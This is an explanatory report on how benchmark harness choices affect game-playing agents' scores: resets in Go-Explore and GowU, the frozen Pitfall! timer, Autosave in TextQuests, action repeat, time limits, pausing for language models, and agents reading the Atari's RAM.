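Lehman and colleagues listed three ways to return to a cell: load the saved position, replay the recorded actions if the game is deterministic, or train a network to travel to a given place. They chose loading for speed. On Montezuma's Revenge, it solved the first level 45 times faster than replaying did, so banning saved positions in a deterministic game slows the search but doesn't stop it. With sticky actions, replaying fails too, and only the trained network is left.

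The team also built that version, and it provides the most direct evidence of what resets contributed. The network receives a goal along with the screen image. To reach a distant cell, it follows the chain of cells through which the search first got there, one at a time. It also trains on its own rare successes, because at first only a lucky run of random moves gets past a difficult obstacle. Once the network reaches the cell, the program explores with random actions half the time and otherwise gives the network further goals, such as a neighbouring cell that may not be in the archive yet.

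A network can fail to return to a saved position, whereas a reset gets there every time. If the network repeats each of 20 learned stages with 95% reliability, it reaches the end of the twentieth only 36% of the time. But a network that has learned to jump over one skull can use the skill again elsewhere, while random exploration has to find the jump again in every room. Over all of training, exploring with the network found more than four times as many new cells as random actions did.

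This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, and both scores were still rising when the runs ended. The Montezuma's Revenge score is more than eight times the earlier record, so the archive helps even without resets, but it is less than 6% of what the version with resets scored using the same kind of cells. Because both versions used domain knowledge, these results don't show how well the archive would work if the agent had neither resets nor a human description of what counts as a place.

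### GowU: resets with sticky actions switched on

Go-Explore's search needed a deterministic game, and nobody had shown that resets would be as useful in a game that stayed unpredictable throughout. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) fill that gap in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* with Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), a Google Research method that searches with sticky actions at the usual probability of 0.25.

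GowU has no archive. On Montezuma's Revenge it runs 128 copies of the game at once, in four groups of 32, and moves them forward together:

1. Each copy picks a random action and holds it for 5 to 15 steps, with a one-in-five chance at each step of a random action instead. If it earns points, it stops at once, so that it keeps the gain before anything can go wrong.
2. The program saves the position of every copy that is still alive. A copy that has lost a life counts as dead.
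3. Among the living copies in a group, the one with the most points is the winner. If several are level, the winner is the one in the least familiar situation. All dead copies restart from the winner's position.
4. If the whole group has died, each copy goes back between one and three saved positions and tries again.
5. After 10 to 20 such rounds, every copy in the group moves to the winner's position. A group whose best score has fallen behind the leader's moves to the leader's position.

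GowU measures familiarity by training one network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The first network predicts poorly on screens unlike those it was trained on, so a large error suggests a new place.

Mhammedi and Cohan explain the advantage of copying survivors with an imaginary maze. At every junction on the correct path, one branch continues and the other leads into a trap, where two thirds of the remaining players die at each step. A lone player who chooses at random gets through D junctions with probability 2⁻ᴰ, about one in a million for 20. Now let a crowd play, and after each step replace the dead with copies of the living. If a fraction x of the crowd is on the correct path, the fraction after the next step is

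x′ = (x/2) / (x + (1 − x)/3) = 3x / (2 + 4x)

The numerator of the first fraction is the half that chose correctly, and the denominator is everyone still alive. Starting from 1, the values fall to 1/2, 3/8, 9/28 and so on towards 1/4, but never below it. On average, at least a quarter of the crowd stays on the right path, however deep the maze goes. The maze is built to suit the method, since its traps kill quickly. Mhammedi and Cohan point out that for any fixed search strategy, one can design a maze that defeats it.

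Montezuma's Revenge also has slow traps, such as a safe but empty room, where survival alone is a poor guide. In eight runs where Mhammedi and Cohan chose winners at random among the survivors, the search failed to complete the first level. The resets were the same as before, so the measure of familiarity made the difference. This is further evidence that permission to reset helps little without a good rule for where to return.

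### What GowU scored

Mhammedi and Cohan ran 100 searches of 400 million frames each on Montezuma's Revenge. The best sequence of saved positions from each search scored 98,249 points on average, about four times the 24,758 from Go-Explore's search without domain knowledge. They then trained networks on these sequences with a version of the backward algorithm. They did ten runs, each using ten sequences, and repeated every run with five random seeds. The networks averaged 196,312 points, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore. The worst of the ten runs averaged 130,501 points and the best averaged 263,111.

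The search's score of 98,249 and the trained networks' score of 196,312 measure different things. In the search, resets let the program keep the result of a lucky move. If sticky actions happen to help Joe across a gap, the program saves the position on the far side and never has to cross that gap again. A line worth 98,249 points joins many such moments, and no player ever went through it in one unbroken game. GowU can work with sticky actions because it stores positions rather than lists of actions, so nothing has to happen the same way twice. The 196,312 is a score for actual play, because the trained networks had no resets when they were scored. They played with sticky actions on, over 500 test games for each selected network.

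GowU searched under a harder rule than Go-Explore and still found more, which strengthens the result. The final scores are harder to compare because Mhammedi and Cohan took Go-Explore's figures from the earlier paper rather than rerunning it. They also changed the backward algorithm, for example by cutting each line into up to ten segments and training on all of them at once. Some of the gain in the final score may therefore come from better training rather than better exploration. Training also took more compute than the search. One search took about 11 hours on 128 processors, with a separate chip for the familiarity network. Training then used 15 to 20 billion frames, equivalent to between eight and ten and a half years of continuous play.

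GowU's results count as free of domain knowledge because its developers gave it no information about rooms, keys or levels, though they did add some rules for particular games. One rule uses stored pictures of a room in Montezuma's Revenge to stop the search from exploiting a bug there. Another treats any loss of points in Pitfall as death. These rules only block bad paths, so they matter much less than Go-Explore's hand-defined cells. With those cells, Go-Explore's score of 1,731,645 is still almost nine times GowU's.

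### The Pitfall! timer

A game of Pitfall! ends after 20 minutes. To let their search run longer, Mhammedi and Cohan had the harness write to the console's memory. Byte 88 holds the minutes and byte 89 the seconds, in a game-specific code that they translated with lookup tables. The harness reset the clock to 19:59 at every step. They avoided 20:00 and 0:00 because both caused unwanted side effects in the game.

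A reset returns the game to a position that ordinary play has already produced. Freezing the clock is a stronger intervention because it creates positions that ordinary play can't, such as Pitfall Harry still running through the jungle after an hour. The search's average of 54,440 points therefore comes from an altered game, and it would be wrong to compare it with scores from the ordinary one.

The clock ran normally again while Mhammedi and Cohan trained and tested the networks. The networks averaged 101,972 points, and *First return, then explore* gives the maximum score as 112,000. Go-Explore had reached about the same level, 102,571, but only with domain knowledge. The networks had to fit their play into 20 minutes, so the frozen clock doesn't undermine their score. But it does limit what the result proves about exploration, because an agent searching with the clock running would get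 cut off on every long route. Readers could not have learned of the change from the final score alone, but Mhammedi and Cohan disclose it and give the exact bytes.

### Autosave in text adventures

The same choice now arises for language models in the scored game itself. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. The player reads a description, types a command such as "open door" or "take lamp", and reads what happens. A game can take a person more than 30 hours, and a wrong move may kill the character or, without warning, make the game impossible to finish.

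The harness's Autosave function saves the game after every command. The model can return to any earlier step by typing a restore command with that step's number. Phan and colleagues added Autosave because people who played these games saved often, to avoid starting again and to try out risky ideas. Resetting to a saved position in Montezuma's Revenge is different, because the console never offered players that option.

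TextQuests compared runs with and without Autosave, which lets the model return to an earlier step. After 500 steps, the gap in progress was more than 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 6% for the smaller Grok 3 Mini. Stronger models have since replaced these 2025 models, but the result is still informative because the gap was larger for the more capable ones. In Go-Explore and GowU, a fixed rule chooses when and where to go back. In TextQuests, the model has to notice that it is stuck, work out which earlier decision was the mistake and return to the right step, within a limit of 500 commands. Resets help only a model that can do this, so a score with Autosave partly measures how well the model uses it.

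When an agent returns to a saved position, the harness keeps the whole session history in the model's input, including abandoned branches. A model can read a note, die in the next room, go back to a point before it found the note and still use what the note said. Progress in a game is the highest percentage of checkpoints that the model has reached at any time in the run, so a failed experiment uses some commands but does not lower the score. A model that takes reckless risks and undoes them can score as well as one that looks ahead.

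### Settings that cannot be rewound

The reset-based results carry over best to tasks where an agent can train in a simulator and act elsewhere. In one Go-Explore experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and got a reward only for succeeding. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, while networks trained on Go-Explore's recordings succeeded in 99% of trials. Mhammedi and Cohan report success rates between 95% and 100% for a simulated robot hand that opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball using only camera images. None of these networks needs resets after training. Neither experiment tested whether they would work on real hardware, which depends on how closely the simulator matches it.

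Results that rely on returning to saved positions are much weaker evidence about an agent that has to discover how to do something in a world without an undo function. Mhammedi and Cohan accept that returning to an arbitrary earlier state is often impractical on physical systems. They measure efficiency by the number of frames, and a death adds almost nothing to that count. GowU constantly sends copies of the agent into danger and replaces those that die. A robot that explored this way would destroy itself within minutes, so a search that uses few frames could still break a ruinous number of machines.

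A search with resets may also find solutions that no amount of practice can make safe. *Go-Explore* gives the example of a busy highway. If the same traffic can be replayed, a program will eventually find a way to run through the gaps, but that route is useless on another day. *First return, then explore* reports that this was not a major problem in the Atari and robot experiments, but predicts that it will be one in other domains, and recommends exploring under uncertainty from the start in those cases. GowU explores under uncertainty but can still save a position it reached by luck, so only the later training shows whether an agent can get there reliably.

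The version of Go-Explore that used a learned policy to return to earlier positions comes closest to an agent without resets, and it did well. But it still got a new game after every death, with all its lives and the pyramid back in its starting state. An agent working outside games may not be able to start over like this.

Mhammedi and Cohan suggest that language models suit their method especially well, because going back only requires restoring an earlier version of the text. This is true while a model is working on a proof or a draft, but not once it has sent an email, deleted a customer's file or made a payment. For such work, the TextQuests score with Autosave is probably too generous, since it credits the best point a model reached. A more relevant test would turn Autosave off and score the state of the game when the model stopped playing.

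## How do action repeat, time limits and pausing change the task?

An Atari game runs at 60 frames a second, but most harnesses repeat each action for several frames. At the usual action repeat of four, the agent makes 15 decisions a second, or one every 67 milliseconds.

Action repeat shortens the task for the agent by reducing the number of decisions it makes. Weng's 400-point route through Montezuma's Revenge takes 1,769 frames. An agent would make 1,769 decisions if it chose on every frame, about 442 at an action repeat of four, and 30 at an action repeat of 60. With more repetition, the learning method has fewer decisions to search for the ones that helped earn the reward for the key.

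Random exploration also carries the character further. Suppose a character moves one unit per frame, left or right at random. In N frames with an action repeat of k, it makes N/k independent moves of k units each, so its typical distance from the start is

k × √(N/k) = √(kN)

An action repeat of four doubles the distance a random player covers in the same playing time, and a repeat of 16 quadruples it. Go-Explore relied on the same effect when it explored at random, since each move usually repeated the last.

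An agent that repeats each action for several frames cannot respond to anything that happens between decisions. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that the benefit of a shorter task can outweigh this loss of control. On some Atari games, agents have learned better when they held each action for as many as 180 frames, or three seconds.

### The best value differs by game

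In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) trained networks by evolutionary search on six games. The networks skipped 0, 20, 60 or 180 frames between decisions, with five runs for each setting. Each run's score was the highest that any of its networks achieved in a single game. This measure is generous because one lucky game can determine the result.

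| Game | Best number of skipped frames | Average score at that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0 | 15.4 |
| Breakout | 0 | 34.2 |
| Q\*bert | 20 | 3,380 |
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | 1,912 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,258 |

Pong and Breakout require the player to put a paddle in exactly the right place, and in Breakout the networks that skipped 180 frames always scored zero. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the best networks decided only once every three seconds. Braylan and colleagues suggest that longer actions made the networks try a wider range of behaviour. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) found a similar tolerance for long frame skips in Seaquest with another learning method. One of its networks scored 2,064 with a frame skip of 8 and 2,093 with 30.

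Both papers also note that very short intervals allow strategies based on superhuman reflexes. An action repeat of four doesn't fully prevent this, since 67 milliseconds is still much shorter than a person's reaction time.

Montezuma's Revenge was not one of the six games, and it would be hard to place in the table. The character's long climbs and walks favour long actions, but a player who holds one direction for three seconds will often walk off a ledge or into the skull. The best fixed action repeat is therefore probably small. GowU's search avoided using a fixed value by varying how long it held each random action.

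A high score at a slow pace may also mean that the agent has found a weakness in its opponent. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents to fight a scripted opponent in Street Fighter II. With an action repeat of four, the agent won 74% of 100 test games. It won 89% with eight, and 100% with 16 and with 60. These agents tended to repeat the same few moves, which the scripted opponent could not counter, even though an agent that decides only once a second, as it does with a repeat of 60, should be easy to beat in a fast fighting game.

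The winning agents did badly against 11 characters they had not trained on. The agent with an action repeat of 16 won an average of 7% of those games, and the agent with an action repeat of four won 14%. The agent that did best, with 33%, had a harness that picked a random duration between 4 and 16 frames for every decision, although it had won only 80% of games against its training opponent. These averages are rough because they are based on 20 games per character. Random durations, like sticky actions, may have helped by making it harder for the agent to rely on one exactly timed routine.

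### Frames and steps

A step is usually one decision by the agent, so with an action repeat of four, a budget of 200 million frames equals 50 million steps. A reader who mistakes 50 million steps for 50 million frames will underestimate the agent's training experience by a factor of four.

The confusion goes back to the early papers. DeepMind's two papers described DQN's frame skipping ambiguously, so the blogger danieltakeshi (2016) wrote a post, *Frame Skipping and Preprocessing for Deep Q Networks on Atari 2600 Games*, to work out how it was done. The term "frame skip" can also mislead. Braylan and colleagues use it for a number one less than the action repeat, so an agent that acts on every frame has a frame skip of 0, and the planners in the original ALE paper, which chose an action every five frames, have a frame skip of 4.

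Measuring training in decisions rather than frames can affect which agent gets more practice. Nguyen and colleagues gave each Street Fighter agent 10 million timesteps. If a timestep is one decision, as is normal in this kind of software, the agent with an action repeat of 60 practised for 600 million frames and the agent with an action repeat of four for 40 million. Some of the slower agent's advantage may then have come from playing 15 times as much.

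Machado and colleagues recommend counting skipped frames in the training budget because they consider how often an agent acts to be part of its method. They also warn against the original ALE paper's practice of setting the budget in episodes. In many games a good player lasts longer, so an agent that improves early gets more practice from the same number of episodes, which exaggerates its lead.

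### What the action set and the life signal give away

An agent given only the useful joystick actions doesn't have to discover which controls matter in that game, as a new player would. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, follow Machado's team in recommending all 18 actions for every game. They add the practical reason that the reduced list for some games differed between versions of the ALE, which had caused trouble for someone trying to reproduce a Breakout score.

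The life signal gives away more. DQN and its relatives estimate the value of an action by moving it towards a target:

r + γ × max over b of q(s′, b)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, b is any action available there, q is the agent's current estimate of future reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the harness ends the training episode when the player loses a life, there is no next situation and the target is r alone. The agent learns that losing a life ends all future reward, although in the full game it would continue with the next life.

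Ending an episode when the agent loses a life can teach caution quickly, but it is misleading where losing a life is worthwhile, as it is on the skull in Montezuma's Revenge. Machado and colleagues cite evidence that the life-loss signal sometimes lowers scores, and recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. Toromanoff and colleagues agree, and argue that it is unfair to compare agents trained with the signal to agents trained without it. A drawback of ending episodes only at game over is that in some games the player must press a particular button to continue after losing a life, and an agent that hasn't learned this can sit idle for a long time. The button is harder to find when the agent has all 18 actions to choose from.

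### Five minutes, thirty minutes or no limit

Machado and colleagues stopped each game after five minutes of play (18,000 frames), while many other researchers allowed 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and keeps scoring until time runs out, so its score is about six times as high with the longer limit.

Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same kind of agent, Rainbow, under each limit. They covered the 58 games that have a registered human world record and scaled the scores so that random play is 0% and the record is 100%.

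| Time limit | Rainbow's median | Rainbow's mean | Games above the world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

The mean rose by almost two thirds and the median by much less, probably because the agent survived long enough to use the extra time in only a minority of games. A reader who saw only the mean could mistake the effect of the longer time limit for an improvement in the agent.

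Time limits also hide real differences between agents. On Atlantis and Video Pinball, several leading agents had nearly identical scores because they had all reached the maximum score possible in 30 minutes. Limits are also easy to get wrong. One paper reported 2,311,815 points on Atlantis, which Toromanoff and colleagues consider almost certainly impossible within 30 minutes. Confusing frames with steps would produce this kind of error. If an 18,000-frame limit is applied as 18,000 steps of four frames each, the game runs for 20 minutes instead of five.

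They recommend setting no limit on playing time, since human records often took hours, and cutting a game off only after five minutes without reward. A rule like this is needed because of a bug in BattleZone, where random play for more than 20 hours neither scored a point nor ended the game. Five minutes is plenty for a competent player of Montezuma's Revenge, who can reach the first key in well under a minute, but it might be too short for a careful explorer in Pitfall!, where treasures are far apart.

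Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life signal. Its median score after 30-minute games was 2.61%, compared with 4.20% based on the scores in the original Rainbow paper. They also averaged over recent games, whereas the original paper reported the best agent's scores, and most of their results came from one run per game. The 1.59-point drop can't be attributed to any one of these changes, but it was nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and DQN under matching rules, which represented several years of research.

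### Does the game wait for the agent?

All of these limits count game time, so none restricts how long the agent may think. The ordinary ALE pauses after every step until it receives the next action. Its first planners would have been 180 times too slow for a real console. The pause mattered little for DQN and its successors, whose small networks choose an action in a fraction of a second. A language model that reasons in words before each move may need several seconds, and without the pause the game would change before it acted.

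*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on ten games from the 1990s, three of them secret. Most of the games keep running while the model thinks. The model receives only the screen and a short description of the goal and controls. A second version, VideoGameBench Lite, pauses the emulator until the model answers.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.48% on the full version and 1.6% on Lite, which pauses the game, but it made the same progress in both. It reached the first checkpoint of Kirby's Dream Land, worth 4.8% of that game, and scored zero on every other game. The Lite score is higher because Lite averages this result over three games, while the full version averages it over ten.

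Pausing did help two other models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which went from 0% to 4.8% on Kirby. This is thin evidence, because there was only one run per game and the gain was a single checkpoint. Still, the results suggest that slow replies were not the main problem for models of that time, since they failed almost everywhere even when the game paused while they replied. Zhang and colleagues saw models repeatedly press "down" to leave a room in Zelda, wherever the character was standing, and waste ammunition in Doom II on an enemy that was already dead.

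Those scores are from May 2025 and say little about current models. Once models became good enough to play whole games, waiting mattered more.

### How GPT-6 Astra finished Portal

In September 2026 an AI enthusiast known as cozyblaze had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play Portal, Valve's first-person puzzle game about moving through linked holes in walls. The model finished the game, and Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model finishes Valve's Portal on its own* reports that it had no walkthrough or scripted help.

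The harness used a modified version of SourcePauseTool, a program that can pause and resume the game. According to *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra模型自主通关3D解谜游戏《传送门》*, a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the game stayed frozen while the model studied a screenshot and the player's position. The model then sent a series of inputs, and the harness unfroze the game to carry them out. tbreak adds that the setup managed the model's context so it could retain information over the long run.

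The whole run took nearly 24 hours, of which about two were active play. It used 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's usual prices. On average, there were about two seconds of play and 24 seconds of waiting per call. If the game had kept running during the waits, plans would have arrived an average of about 24 seconds late.

The result is strong evidence of planning. Portal's rooms can't be solved by pressing buttons at random, so the model had to understand each one, work out a sequence of moves, notice when it failed and keep going through the entire game. Playing with pauses still requires all of this, and it still tests whether a model can learn a game's rules by trying things and observing the result.

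But pausing removes the need to react. In a running game, a player has to notice a danger and respond before it arrives, and aim for where things will be when the action takes effect. The player must also decide how long to think, because a quick, rough answer may be more useful than a better one that arrives too late. The Portal run tested none of these abilities, and the supplied coordinates made it easier for the model to work out where it was. Cozyblaze did not claim otherwise, and said the run should not count as a standardised benchmark of AI ability.

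The effect of pausing depends on the game. Civilization and Pokémon wait for the player anyway, so a pausing harness changes almost nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge, pausing matters only in some places. Without it, Joe can still stand safely on many platforms while a slow model thinks, but not in the path of the skull.

### Playing with a delay

An agent can keep acting in a running game if it plans far enough ahead. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, built a harness in which the model adds actions to a queue, and the game executes one every 200 milliseconds while the model works on the next batch. Let L be the time the model takes to reply, P the playing time covered by the actions already in the queue, and C the playing time covered by the new batch. To avoid running out of actions, the agent needs

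P ≥ L and C ≥ L, so P + C ≥ 2L

The queued actions have to last until the model's reply arrives, and the new batch has to last until the reply after that. A model that takes four seconds to reply must therefore plan at least eight seconds beyond the picture it has seen. A longer queue protects against slow replies but delays the model's response to anything unexpected.

The team tested this on GameWorld, a benchmark of browser games, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B. With three-second batches, the model often replied too late, and the queue was empty more than half the time. It made 21.83% of the possible progress on 31 tasks, compared with 26.46% with six-second batches. The harness sets the batch length, so the score depended on the harness as well as on the model's delay.

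Qiu and colleagues trained a much smaller model on other games for this way of playing. It scored 21.82%, matching the larger model at three seconds, because it was faster and kept its queue fuller. The larger model still scored much higher on puzzles (45.52% against 24.13%), while the smaller one did better in platform and running games. A real-time score combines speed with quality of thought, so two models with the same total may have very different strengths. If the harness had paused the game, the larger model would probably have scored higher overall.

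### Programs that play while the model is away

In the other approach in the same paper, Qwen3.8-27B does its slow thinking while the game isn't running. It writes a program to play the game, watches a recording of how the program played, and revises it. During play, the program reads the screen and picks each action without the model. One program for the puzzle game 2048 did this in about five milliseconds. In a surfing game with a target of 800 points, the first program scored 751 and the revised one scored 893.

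Over 170 tasks, these programs averaged 47.80% progress, against 30.90% for the small model playing directly. The comparison favours the programs, because each of their results is the best of up to eight one-minute attempts, while the small model's is from a single three-minute game. Taking the small model's best of four games raises its score to 44.57%, which removes most of the gap. On 31 tasks where Qwen3.8-27B both wrote the programs and played directly, the programs led by 5.84 points (95% interval −1.60 to 13.15). Writing programs may well be the better method, but the original 16.9-point gap overstates its advantage.

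The experiment does show that a slow model can write a program that plays quickly. Weng's Breakout program, described earlier, reacts to the ball in the same way, but Weng's harness let the game wait for the program. Programs that have to meet a real deadline are better evidence of real-time play. The model that wrote such a program should get credit for working out how to play, but the quick reactions are the program's.

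### Lumine 2

Some agents now play long modern games without any pause. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) presents an agent that reads the raw screen and controls the keyboard and mouse while the game runs. The agent finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. The average player needs about 27.3 hours for Cyberpunk 2077, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

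Lumine 2 runs on one consumer graphics card, which it shares with the game. To keep up, it stores the last 24 seconds of play in detail, along with a longer record that covers several minutes. It had to act throughout its run. GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal took about as much real time as Lumine 2's but contained only two hours of play.

Lumine 2 learned from more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, so finishing Cyberpunk 2077 doesn't show that it could work out an unfamiliar game. It also completed Phantom Liberty, an expansion with its own story that was absent from the training data. That is better evidence, though the controls and style of play were still familiar. Zou reports that basic control is no longer the main obstacle and that the agent's recurring failures come from problems with memory and with learning during play.

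### Charging for thinking time

Real-time scores are hard to reproduce because a faster chip or a less busy server can improve them without any change to the model. The robot's scores in *Physical Atari* are hard to reproduce for a similar reason, since they depend on its motors and camera.

A harness can avoid this by pausing the game while the agent responds, then imposing a fixed delay. Qiu and colleagues did this when they trained their small model. The browser stopped while the model wrote its reply, then ran for exactly three seconds on the actions already queued before the new ones took effect. The model faced the same delay every time, however fast the computer was.

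An agent can still play well with a fixed delay. In a simulated block-stacking game, a badly timed drop makes the tower narrower. With a three-second delay, a hand-written program whose only input was the screen completed the 30-layer tower in 14 of 16 games. The small model, after extra training on that game, averaged about four layers. The program succeeded because its author had built in rules for interpreting the picture and predicting the block's movement.

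## What changes when the agent reads the game's memory instead of the screen?

An agent that plays from the screen has to find the player, the enemies and the score in an image of 33,600 pixels. The harness can remove the need for this search by giving the agent the console's memory, where the game already stores these facts as numbers. According to the Farama Foundation's *Montezuma Revenge* page, a single setting determines whether the agent receives a colour image, a greyscale image or the 128 bytes of RAM.

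### What the 128 bytes hold

The bytes come without labels. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, supplied them for 22 games. They studied disassemblies, which are listings of a game's machine code with notes by hobbyists, and checked which byte held which fact. The result, the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, has 308 labels, 15 of them for Montezuma's Revenge. A notebook of code, the University of Stuttgart's *Get RAM state of Montezuma's Revenge*, shows all 15 with their values at one moment of play:

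| Subject | Labels | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Panama Joe | `player_x`, `player_y`, `player_direction` | 46, 235, 76 |
| The skull | `enemy_skull_x`, `enemy_skull_y` | 58, 240 |
| Key or monster | `key_monster_x`, `key_monster_y` | 132, 254 |
| Place | `level`, `room_number`, `room_state` | 0, 15, 10 |
| Lives and items | `num_lives`, `items_in_inventory_count` | 1, 0 |
| Score | `score_0`, `score_1`, `score_2` | 1, 8, 0 |

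The other 113 bytes hold timers and whatever else the game has to keep track of.

Even a labelled byte may need decoding. The byte for Joe's vertical position holds 235, but the screen has only 210 rows. The notebook subtracts the value from 320 to get row 85, and adds 35 to the skull's horizontal position. Its programmers found these corrections by hand. One byte can also hold several facts. For example, plangym, a Python library for planning in games, reads the objects Joe is carrying from byte 65, in which three of the eight bits stand for keys.

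### What gets easier

An agent that reads RAM doesn't have to locate objects in a picture. It also doesn't miss objects that the console draws only on certain frames. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* explains that the shots in Space Invaders appear on every second frame, so an agent that receives only the other frames never sees them. A single picture of a ball also doesn't show which way it is moving, but Bellemare and colleagues point out that the current contents of RAM describe the game's situation without any history.

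Reading RAM helps more in some games than in others. Anand and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could recover the RAM labels from a neural network's summary of the picture, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong answers and missed cases. When the network had random weights, the classifier scored 0.68 on Montezuma's Revenge but only 0.17 on Pong. When the network was trained on the labels themselves, the classifier scored 0.87 on both. Small objects such as balls and missiles were generally the hardest to locate, so RAM access probably helps most in games like Pong and Breakout.

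Seeing evidently adds little to the difficulty of Montezuma's Revenge, at least in the first room. The pictures in this test came from random play, which rarely gets past that room. An agent with RAM access would have its exact distance from the skull, but it would still get no reward before the first key, and it couldn't read from memory that keys open doors.

### Four kinds of access

| What the agent receives | What the harness has already done | What the agent still has to do |
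|---|---|---|
| Screen image only | At most resized, merged or stacked the pictures | Find the objects, track them, decide what to do |
| List of objects | Found and named each object and measured its position, often its speed too | Decide what to do |
| Raw RAM | Copied the bytes | Work out which bytes matter, decide what to do |
| Screen image, while the harness reads RAM | Used memory to set rewards, end episodes or guide training | The same as with the screen alone, but with extra guidance |

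Object lists for Atari usually come from OCAtari, a software package that can build them from either the screen image or RAM. Raw RAM contains more information than an object list, but the list is usually more helpful because somebody has already decided, for each game, what counts as an object and how to find it.

### When only the harness reads memory

A harness can read the game's RAM without passing it to the agent, and readers can easily miss this. In plangym's version of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent receives the colour picture by default. But after every step, the harness checks byte 55, which signals a death, and byte 58, which counts lives, and ends the episode if the player's character has died. A researcher using plangym could truthfully write that the agent learned from pixels and not mention these checks. The omission would do little harm here, because a death is also visible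 on the screen, and plangym also checks the screen for it.

Reading memory would matter much more if it affected the rewards. Suppose a harness gave the agent a bonus reward whenever the room-number byte took a new value. The agent's input would still be the screen image, and its published score would still count only the game's own points. But the bonus would encourage it to move from room to room, which is the guidance that DQN lacked. Go-Explore's domain knowledge served a similar purpose using facts read off the screen. The harness that froze the Pitfall! clock went further and wrote to memory.

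A game's memory can also shape which features an agent learns to pick out from the screen. *Reasoning-Modulated Representations* (2021) recorded the RAM before and after each action and trained a network to predict every bit of the later state. It then used what that network had learned to help a second network learn from pixels.

Papers usually describe the agent's observations separately from its rewards and episode rules, or leave the rewards and rules to the code, so readers can miss that the harness uses the game's memory. The software that Anand and colleagues published makes such use easy because it returns the RAM labels in a dictionary called `info`, separate from the picture. Any part of the harness can read that dictionary without changing what the agent observes. A paper that says its agent "learns from pixels" has therefore described the agent's input but not what the harness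 did with memory.

### More information can be harder to learn from

Early experiments, now of historical interest, gave mixed results. Bellemare and colleagues built a learner that received all 1,024 bits of RAM and every combination of two bits, about 524,000 pairs. It scored 4.0 on Breakout. In 2016, the researchers behind *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* gave RAM to a DQN-style learner, either in place of the screen or together with it:

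| Input | Breakout | Seaquest | Bowling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 213 | 1,808 | 54 |
| RAM, smaller network | 100 | 1,360 | 58 |
| RAM, larger network | 178 | 2,680 | 66 |
| Screen and RAM, simpler network | 144 | 489 | not given |
| Screen and RAM, deeper network | 68 | 1,700 | not given |

These scores come from the best stage of each training run, which inflates all of them. When the researchers retested the Breakout networks with new random seeds, scores fell by about 30%.

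Agents that read RAM outscored agents that read the screen on two games and scored lower on the third. Adding two layers to the RAM network nearly doubled its scores on Breakout and Seaquest, although its input was the same. Networks that received both RAM and the screen still scored below the screen-only network on both games where the researchers tried them. The RAM agents also did not use Seaquest's oxygen level or its count of rescued divers.

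One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels in an image usually belong to the same object, and image networks are designed to use this. Neighbouring bytes in memory may be unrelated, so a network has to learn which bytes belong together.

### Codex with and without RAM

Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* also compared the two inputs, using programs that Codex wrote for 57 Atari games. Half of the 342 runs were in image mode and half in RAM mode. In image mode, a program could use only the observations the game returned at each step. In RAM mode, the instructions also allowed it to read the 128 bytes of RAM. Codex had to count every step used for probing and debugging, and after each new best score it had to simplify the program and check that the score held.

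Weng reports human-normalised scores, which put different games on one scale:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0 and the human reference 1. The median across games was as follows:

| Steps of play | Image mode | RAM mode |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| About 9.7 million | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Codex's median result was lower when it was allowed to read memory. It may have spent effort decoding bytes when it could have identified objects by colour, which is easy in Atari's simple graphics. But there were only three runs per game and mode, and Weng gives no margin of error for the medians. The results are good evidence that reading RAM did not give Codex a large advantage, and weaker evidence that it made Codex play worse.

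Two standard versions of PPO had medians of about 0.88 and 0.92 at 10 million steps. Codex was well ahead of them at 1 million steps and slightly behind by the end. A step in Weng's runs was one frame. If the PPO runs used the usual action repeat of four, their 10 million steps covered four times as much play as 10 million of Weng's. The comparison also leaves out the computation Codex used to read, write code and watch replays.

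Weng's most favourable figure for Codex, a median of 1.18, uses the best of six runs for each game, three in each of two input modes. It indicates what the search could reach with luck and a choice of input. A single run in a mode chosen beforehand would usually score lower.

### The Breakout program and its 14,504 steps

In a separate experiment, Codex developed its perfect Breakout program mainly using RAM. It first found the paddle, ball and bricks by their colour in the picture, then searched the 128 bytes of RAM for values that changed along with them. The first program to use those bytes scored 99, and a later one scored 387.

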